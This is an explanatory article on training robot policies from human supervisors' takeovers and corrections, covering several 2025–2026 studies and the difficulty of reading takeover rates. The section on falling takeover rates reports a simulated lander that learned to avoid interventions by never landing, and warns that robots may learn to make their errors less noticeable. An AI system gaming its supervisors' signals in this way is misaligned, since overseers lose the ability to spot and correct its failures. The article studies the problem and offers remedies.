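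Operators can also take over too early. In a simulated drawer-opening task, *TimelyDAgger* (2026) kept the amount of expert data fixed and varied only the moment of takeover. The resulting policies succeeded 42% of the time when the expert took over immediately and 78% when the expert took over at step 80. Much of the data from immediate takeovers presumably covers parts of the task that the robot could already do.

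Inattentive operators harm training by leaving errors uncorrected. In the invented System B, 11% of the actions that operators did not override were wrong, not much less than the 15% for all its actions. Software that treated the absence of an override as approval would train the next version to repeat those errors. The same assumption would do almost no harm for System A, whose operators missed only one error. A supervisor with automation bias therefore affects the robot's later behaviour as well as the current attempt.

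Takeovers made from habit produce the opposite error. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices took over significantly earlier than experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. Novices relied on clear cues, such as a robot that had stalled or was close to an obstacle. If a novice takes over whenever the robot nears a wall, the software will keep labelling good approaches to walls as bad.

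### What supervisors do in practice

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tests these assumptions most directly. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, producing about 200,000 steps. To judge each action, the researchers trained a separate reference policy that could estimate how far the robot was from finishing.

By that measure, the robot's actions just before a takeover were hardly worse than its actions at other times. The difference was that progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. This undermines the idea that a takeover identifies a single bad action, although it could still be roughly right to treat the seconds before a takeover as bad. Participants were meant to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the protocol may have produced part of the result.

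The corrections were also less expert than many training methods assume. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant and task. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended further from the goal than it started. Some of these people may have been pursuing a different but workable plan, such as grasping an object from the other side, which the reference policy would score too low.

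Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a hint about what to try. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the steps a human controlled. It keeps the bonus from spreading to earlier steps, because that would reward the robot for getting into situations that need correction. Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of trials on a task that used two robot arms to put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket. A similar method without the bonus never completed the whole task.

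### Judging actions by their outcome

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, uses operators' corrections without assuming that operators approve of whatever they leave uncorrected. $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. People label each attempt a success or a failure. A second model, the value function, learns from these labels to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done.

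The software then gives each action a score, called its advantage, for how much it helped. If the value function estimates that 80 steps remain, and 10 steps later estimates that 60 remain, the robot has made 20 steps of progress in 10, so the advantage is +10. If the estimate instead rises to 85, the advantage is −15. The software labels an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and negative otherwise. The policy trains on all the actions with their labels, and when the robot works, the policy runs with the label set to positive.

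In the cup example, the first nine seconds would no longer count as good just because nobody intervened. A mistake at second 5 could get a negative label if the value function detected that the cup was tipping. Human corrections, however, always get a positive label. That is reasonable if experts always correct well, but Amin and colleagues concede that even expert operators can't guarantee consistent quality, and Teegavarapu and colleagues' results suggest that labelling every correction as positive could cause problems when supervisors are less skilled.

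Amin and colleagues measured throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, as well as the success rate.

| Task | Data in each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts, no corrections | Throughput up 50% after two rounds |
| Folding a T-shirt with the collar up | 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success after two rounds |
| Assembling cardboard boxes | 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled after two rounds |

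On the box task, throughput fell after the first round, then rose. If each attempt with corrections took the full ten minutes allowed, those attempts would total 60 hours of robot time per round, with the human in control for only part of it. On espresso making and a harder laundry task, training on the data collected on the robots more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate.

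The two laundry results in the table show that a robot with a reasonable starting policy can improve a lot without corrections. The box policy learned from attempts with and without corrections, so its improvement can't be attributed to corrections alone. Amin and colleagues think corrections are useful for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself, but poorly suited to subtler matters such as speed.

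*PathTime-VLA* (2026) also found that corrections helped with some tasks more than others. They raised success on an insertion task from 9 to 19 trials out of 20, and on opening a microwave from 15 to 19. On a task with tape and a drawer, success stayed at 19. Corrections helped most where the robot had a specific difficulty to get past, as expected from the 2020 work on bottlenecks.

### Fleets of robots

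With many robots, the supervisors' time becomes the limiting factor. *SOP* (2026) describes a system that feeds experience from a fleet into central training while the robots keep working, so it can use corrections before the next batch. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) trained a single policy on autonomous attempts and corrections from 16 two-armed robots. The policy averaged a 95% success rate on eight tasks, including restocking groceries.

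In *HELP* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, two people supervised twelve robots. One walked the floor, reset the robots and decided when a takeover was needed, and the other took over remotely. The success rate reached 80% to 95% on four tasks, and throughput rose to between 1.7 and 4.2 times that of the starting model. A person watching twelve robots will miss more than a person watching one, so the absence of a takeover is weaker evidence in such a fleet. HELP instead selects useful segments of the robots' own attempts for training. With the same amount of correction, adding those segments raised the success rate 1.5 to 3 times as much as corrections alone did.

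The largest of these fleets had 96 robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) started with policies trained on demonstrations, which averaged 36.3% success over five tasks. Training on human corrections from many robots, using HG-DAgger, raised this to 81.0%. The researchers then stopped collecting corrections, and people only reset the robots and labelled each attempt a success or a failure. The policy learned from the successful attempts, especially segments that resembled the moments before a failure, and the average rose to 97.3%.

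| Task | Robots in the last stage | Success after corrections | Success after the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

Adding robots to the correction stage helped at first, but success then levelled off on the two phone tasks and fell on the stool. The researchers suggest that people's limited capacity to monitor and intervene may explain this, which is plausible, but the mix of data also changed. The last stage also needed enough robots, since with only eight it made the policies for the stool and for phone packaging worse.

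### Why a falling takeover rate is ambiguous

Developers want takeovers to become rarer with each round of training, but the rate can fall for at least three reasons. In this invented example, supervisors never take over needlessly.

| | Attempts with an error | Errors that prompt a takeover | Takeovers per 100 attempts | Uncorrected errors per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 20% | 90% | 18 | 2 |
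| Later, if the robot improved | 10% | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| Later, if the supervisor relaxed | 20% | 45% | 9 | 11 |
| Later, if the robot's errors became less noticeable | 20% | 45% | 9 | 11 |

The log would show the same halving in all three cases. If the software counts every uncorrected action as approved, the last two cases also get worse over time, because the next round of training includes 11 errors per 100 attempts as examples of good behaviour.

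Training that rewards a robot for avoiding takeovers can make its errors less noticeable. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) demonstrates an extreme case with a simulated lunar lander. A simulated supervisor stopped the lander only if it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF, an existing method that penalises takeovers and has no other information about the task, produced a policy that avoided them by staying away from the ground. Landing would have scored the same as hovering, so the policy did not have to land.

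Their remedy adds a second term to what the policy maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\right].$$

Here $\phi$ is the probability of a takeover, and $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. The second term penalises the new policy $\pi$ for departing from the starting policy $\pi_0$, and $\omega$ sets the strength of the penalty. The starting policy encoded some information about how to land, and with this term the lander learned to land without being stopped.

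The remedy depends on that starting policy. When Pronovost and colleagues used one that had learned only from takeovers, the success rate stayed near 50%. RLIF worked well when the supervisor intervened against almost any poor action, so penalising takeovers is a reasonable method if supervisors are that strict.

The supervisor was a program that never got tired or more trusting, so the experiment isolates the effect of training but is a poor guide to how often this happens under human supervision. People would probably take over a lander that hovered forever, since Teegavarapu and colleagues' participants reacted to stalled progress. A more likely problem is a robot that becomes slow and cautious, but not quite slow enough to make anyone take over. The slowdown would show up in throughput but not in the takeover rate.

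Takeover rates are also hard to compare between methods. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) divides the number of steps under human control by the length of the attempt, counting a question that the human answers without touching the controls as one step. In simulation, it reports 0.058 for its own method, 0.20 for HG-DAgger and 0.27 for a third method. But the human decides when to step in under HG-DAgger, while the other two methods request help, so the comparison mixes overrides with handover requests. *BEE* warns that the intervention rates in one of its comparisons aren't directly comparable.

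Even for one task, the reduction in human intervention depends on how it is measured. In the backpack experiment, Q-OIL needed 17 takeovers during training, 53% fewer than the 36 needed by the method without the bonus. The share of steps under human control was only 28% lower, at 18.1% compared with 25.2%. If the two runs were equally long, the average takeover lasted about 50% longer with Q-OIL.

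The clearest test of whether the robot has improved is to run it with nobody allowed to intervene. *Learning from Fleet Experience* did this with 120 attempts per task, on two robots that had contributed no training data. Such a test is acceptable when a failure means a badly packed phone, but not when the robot is a car on a public road.

Where a robot still needs a supervisor, developers could occasionally run an old version of its policy without telling the supervisor. If the supervisor took over in 18% of that version's attempts in the first week and takes over in 9% now, on the same tasks, the supervisor's behavior must have changed.
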